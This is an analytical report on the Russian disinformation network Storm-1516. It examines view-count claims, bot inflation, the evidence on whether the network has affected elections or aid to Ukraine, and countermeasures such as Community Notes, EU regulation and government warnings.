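| Votes and policy | Election results and politicians' remarks | A way to separate the fakes from other causes |

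### Where "hundreds of millions" comes from

The claim that Storm-1516 has reached hundreds of millions of people comes from a February 2026 NewsGuard article. Its subheading refers to 30 false claims about France and Germany "reaching hundreds of millions of viewers", but in the text Huet and colleagues report 274 million views on X for 34 claims since January 2025. Their figures for the 30 claims from 2025 add up to 244 million views.

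The total of 274 million views is well documented, but it is not a count of viewers, since 274 million people would be nearly twice the combined population of France and Germany. Linvill and Warren (2025), in *Ukraine*, also mistake views for viewers when they write that 12.4 million "users" viewed a single post.

Views also varied widely between stories. Four of the 34 claims date from early 2026 and had 29 million views between them, of which the false story about Macron and Epstein accounted for 20.4 million. In 2025, claims averaged about eight million views each in both halves of the year. Total views rose by 50 per cent in the second half because the operators released more stories.

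X can count a view each time a user sees a post, so someone who scrolls past the same video on five accounts can add five views to the total. Operators can also pay to show a post to people who don't follow them. In December 2024, Project Lakhta accounts used sponsored posts on X to spread a false story that French police had released a migrant accused of rape. The people who saw those posts may have been real, but the number of views depended partly on the advertising budget.

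Bots can raise a post's view count even if no person sees it. In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using "an army of bots" to inflate the counts on fake posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The posts were part of the Matryoshka campaign, not Storm-1516. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written digest of the coverage, cites researchers who saw Matryoshka's posts jump to 200,000 views in the first hour and then level off. It also cites Mother Jones' estimate that one post had probably reached only a few thousand users. If both figures are right, the view count was dozens of times larger than the audience.

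Reducing Storm-1516's totals by the same factor would be wrong, because the network relies more on accounts with real followers and nobody has shown inflation on that scale in its posts. X's counters also leave out people who came across a story on Telegram, a podcast or Russian television. With possible errors in both directions, the number of people reached is unknown, though it is very unlikely to be anywhere near 274 million.

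### Belief, votes and aid to Ukraine

No published survey seems to have measured how many people believe any of the network's stories. The closest evidence is the experiment by Wack and colleagues, in which DC Weekly's AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as its copied ones. The experiment compared only two kinds of article, so it doesn't show how a staged video affects people's opinions of Zelensky.

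Election results are hard to interpret. Orbán lost in Hungary despite the network's efforts, as Meduza notes, but he might have lost by more without them. In Germany, the AfD doubled its share of the vote between 2021 and 2025. An unofficial summary of Bloomberg's podcast *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* presents this as a sign that disinformation probably moved some voters at the margin, but polls already had the party close to 20 per cent before the operators released their first fake of the campaign in December 2024.

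Aid to Ukraine is a better test, because cutting it seems to be the operators' main aim. Huet and colleagues cite figures from the Kiel Institute, a German think tank, showing that American aid fell by 99 per cent in 2025, while European military aid was 67 per cent above its 2022–2024 average. Yet the operators concentrated on France and Germany that year and aimed only one false claim at the United States, down from 11 in 2024.

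On 26 November 2025, a site imitating the Daily Express published a false story that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had injured an airport worker while piloting his plane. The story received 7.8 million views in four days. Two days after it appeared, the German parliament passed a budget that added €3 billion in support for Ukraine.

None of this proves that the fakes had no effect. NewsGuard thinks the operators switched targets because Europe had taken over the funding, which would mean the aid prompted the fakes rather than the reverse. The American stories of 2024 could have contributed to the later cut, but Donald Trump's return to the presidency explains it far more directly.

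### The case that the operation matters

Linvill and Warren make the fullest argument for taking the network seriously. Their main example is a fake video, which they believe Storm-1516 made, of men in Ukrainian uniforms shooting and burning a mannequin dressed as a Trump supporter. It appeared in late October 2024 on a Russian-language channel on Discord, a chat service, and then passed through a Telegram channel, a separatist politician's account and a Pravda site. On 7 November, two days after the US election, the pro-Russian account Lord Bebo posted it on X and drew nearly 100,000 views. Twenty-six minutes later, another pro-Russian account, @OCanonist, posted it with a demand to "defund this degenerate country". That post drew 12.4 million views and was shared more than 26,000 times.

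They compare the campaign to grassroots lobbying. On this view, the operators need to make Trump's existing supporters angrier about Ukraine, so that abandoning it does him less political harm, but they don't need to convert anyone who supports Ukraine. The added anger would have a real political effect, but a survey that measured only changed minds would miss it.

The stories can also shape what people talk about. At its height, the false murder story made up about a third of the conversation about Zelensky on X, and the Cartier story briefly made up 11 per cent, according to the podcast summary. Even people who reject such a story spend time on it, and Ukraine has to answer it. Repetition may also make the stories more believable. Psychologists have often found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have met it before, and the operators have been inventing purchases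 by Zelensky since 2023.

Politicians have also used the material. Vance's remark about a yacht shows that a senator can use a fabrication as an example within weeks of its release, whether or not it changed his vote.

Linvill and Warren add that support for Ukraine has fallen among conservative Americans, and that the reasons people give often resemble the network's stories. This is the weakest part of their case. As Linvill has said, the operators look for complaints Americans already have, so one would expect a resemblance even if the stories had persuaded nobody. They acknowledge that "we can't know for sure the real impact".

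### The sceptical case

Renée DiResta, who has studied foreign influence campaigns for years, objects that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she recalls that researchers sometimes looked into an ominous-sounding campaign with a huge number of fake accounts and found that it had spent months "yelling into the void".

Some of Storm-1516's stories have clearly spread widely, but many have not. Half of the first twelve that Linvill and Warren found had fewer than 1,000 posts each, by their conservative estimate. The mannequin video spent almost two weeks in obscure places, and even Lord Bebo's post reached a modest audience by the network's standards. One other post produced nearly all the views of the video that Linvill and Warren report on X. The people who saw it there were also those most likely to dislike Ukraine already.

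The people who make the fakes have an interest in overstating what they achieve. Leaked documents link the false story that Zelensky bought his mother a flat in Dubai to the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*. The story had millions of views. A company that sells such work to the Kremlin has good reason to report that number without checking how many of the viewers were bots or already hated Zelensky.

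Western alarm can help these contractors. Bernhard and Hock call Storm-1516 one of Russia's "most effective" disinformation campaigns, a judgement the contractors could cite when asking for more money. It is fair as a comparison of distribution, since Huet and colleagues found that Matryoshka's videos typically spread far less, but it isn't evidence that Storm-1516 persuades people. If Russia's aim is chaos, officials' warnings may also spread some of it. Before the 2026 midterms, Congressman Jim Himes told reporters that the Russians wanted "a sense of chaos and anarchy" and described the situation as "a carnival", NPR reported.

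The evidence suggests that Storm-1516 can sometimes dominate a day's argument on X and give politicians who oppose aid something to cite, but nobody has shown that it has changed an election result or a decision on aid.

### The accounts that did not go quiet

In October 2026, many people on X were ready to believe in a much larger Russian presence. Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Within a day of the third strike, users were claiming that accounts run from Russia had gone quiet among supporters of the AfD, Trump and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most widely shared posts together had 6.3 million views.

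The chart they cited most often, from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, showed automated traffic from Yandex's network dropping to 0.4 per cent of its recent peak. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that most of that traffic comes from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. That program stops when Yandex goes offline, and the chart doesn't count social media accounts. One version of the chart, with 674,000 views, carried Reform UK's logo although it contained no data about the party.

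Graphika then checked the accounts themselves and found that 1,022 accounts in communities associated with the AfD published 40,365 posts on Sunday 11 October, down 4 per cent from the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. During the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had changed by as much as 38 per cent from one week to the next. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had posted a chart showing a 56 per cent fall without naming a source, and the French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim. Other research teams that follow influence accounts found no significant decline either, according to Crosscheck's *London Economic* (2026).

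Graphika's test rules out the claim that the strikes had silenced a large part of the AfD's online support. The users who spread that claim had mistaken real supporters of a party they disliked for Russian bots. The test doesn't prove that these communities contain no Russian accounts, because an operator in Moscow could post without using Yandex's data centres, and Storm-1516 relies heavily on people and servers outside Russia.

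### Accounts, outlets and web addresses

Companies and governments have tried to interrupt the chain at every stage. AI companies can try to disrupt the first stage, fabrication, by closing accounts used to make fakes, but Dougan's network got round this by running its own models.

Removing a burner account rarely stops a story, because the operators need the account only until someone else copies the video. Platforms have often left these accounts up. In spring 2025, X still hosted the account of Shahzad Nasir, the invented reporter behind the false yacht story of November 2023. X acted much faster in the Talarico case, but larger accounts had already reposted the video.

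At the layering stage, most of the pressure on outlets that sell articles has come from journalists questioning them, usually too late to stop other sites from citing the story. The outlets could do more good by insisting on knowing who the customer is before they publish.

Hosting companies can take down fake newspapers, but the operators can quickly register replacements. Huet and colleagues report that since July 2025 the operators have repeatedly used web addresses that imitate real news organisations. This may have made takedowns easier, because a newspaper can object to the misuse of its name without proving that a foreign government is behind it. The false France-Soir site was offline within about three weeks of publishing the Macron story, although it is unclear who closed it, and the story had already spread widely.

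The amplifying accounts look like a better target. Heute's *Studie zeigt ganzes Ausmaß der Desinformation auf X* (2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts about the war in Ukraine, which found that a tiny group of accounts spread much of the disinformation. An account with hundreds of thousands of followers takes years to build, so losing one should hurt the operators more than losing a burner account. But X let Johnny Midnight, the network's most active known distributor, return a week after banning it, and the operators can hire replacements cheaply.

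### Community Notes

X's main answer to false posts is Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write short corrections. A note appears under a post only if users who have disagreed about other notes agree that this one is helpful. Columbia Journalism Review cites a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that found that posts with a visible note got fewer reposts and likes.

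Bloomberg found notes on fewer than 20 per cent of nearly 200 Storm-1516 fakes, according to the unofficial podcast summary. Bloomberg's own page for *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* confirms the "nearly 200" and says few posts get a correction in real time, but it gives no percentage. The figure is plausible, but if the reporters checked only one post for each story, other copies may have carried a note. In 2023, ProPublica reviewed 2,000 debunked posts about the Israel–Hamas war and found that the same false image could have a note in one post and none in another. About 80 per cent of those posts had no note, so Storm-1516's stories seem to escape correction about as often as other viral falsehoods.

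Notes also tend to appear late. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) examined popular false claims about two American hurricanes and found that only 10 per cent of the sample received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. The most successful post of the false Walz video was online for less than half that time.

The requirement for agreement protects Community Notes from one-sided campaigns, but it works badly when people disagree along party lines about a plain fact. In 2026 a false rumour spread that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch. Users wrote fifty notes against it, but none appeared, according to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. Nobody has linked that rumour to Russia, but Storm-1516's election stories divide voters in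 the same way. Fortune (2025) reported that more than 90 per cent of all notes are never published. That figure includes duplicates and bad notes, so it overstates the share of falsehoods that go uncorrected.

A published Community Note on X can disappear if later ratings are unfavourable. MediaPost's *Journalists Make Up 'Backbone' Of Community Notes On X* summarises Bloomberg's 2025 analysis of 1.1 million notes. More than 40 per cent of a sample of notes about Russia and Ukraine had vanished after publication, including 229 of 392 on posts by Russian officials and state media. Organised voting could explain this, but so could ordinary disagreement about the war.

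Fewer people are writing notes, too. Indicator (2025) counted 26 per cent fewer in the first ten months of 2025 than a year earlier. X has since let AI accounts write them, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers the period to March 2026, reports that 27 had enrolled. An AI account can draft a correction soon after a fake appears, but people still have to rate it, and most notes don't get past that stage. The weakness now matters beyond X because Meta has adopted a similar system for its American users, according to ISD.

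### X and the European Union

X declined to comment on Bloomberg's findings. It has long argued that Community Notes is fairer than professional fact-checking because users with different opinions have to agree and the company does not decide what is true. The argument has some merit, since a note that people from both sides have approved is harder to dismiss as partisan than a government's statement.

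In December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. The fine concerned the design of X's blue tick, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its public data. All three are relevant to Storm-1516, because a paid tick makes an anonymous account look verified, an advertising archive can reveal who paid to promote a post, and researchers need data to find accounts that work together. X was not fined for hosting the network's stories or ordered to remove any. A separate EU inquiry into how X deals with manipulation was still open.

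American officials, including Vance, attacked the fine as punishment for refusing to censor. That charge fits this decision poorly, because X could comply with all three demands without deleting any opinions. It would fit better if the EU began telling X which stories to take down. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) calls the law's crisis response so far "patchy".

### Warnings to voters and the free-speech objection

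Governments can also warn people before or soon after they see a fake, as US agencies did in 2024 and Germany's interior ministry did in 2025. Before France's municipal elections of March 2026, VIGINUM issued a guide to help local politicians recognise campaigns such as Storm-1516, according to Huet and colleagues. This lets likely victims prepare a denial without knowing what the story will be. Nobody has published evidence that the guide reduced the spread of a fake.

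By contrast, the US government has dismantled the units that worked on foreign disinformation at the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the State Department, according to the podcast summary. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed his department's office in April 2025 and accused it of trying to silence Americans.

The objection behind these closures is serious, because an agency that looks for foreign propaganda has to read what citizens post, and Americans often repeat Storm-1516's stories in good faith. Officials may then treat an unpopular opinion as a foreign one, as X users did with AfD supporters after the Yandex strikes. A platform may also find it hard to refuse a request from the government that regulates it.

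But these risks depend on what the government does. Georgia's Secretary of State asked X to take down speech when he requested the removal of the false Haitian video. Federal agencies announced that Russians had made the video, which left anyone free to watch and share it. The government could give up the power to request removals and keep the power to name a video's source, with a rule that officials publish their evidence. Closing the units removed both powers. In October 2026, Graphika and university researchers publicly traced the false Talarico video to Storm-1516, but they lacked access to the intercepts and payment records that a government may hold.
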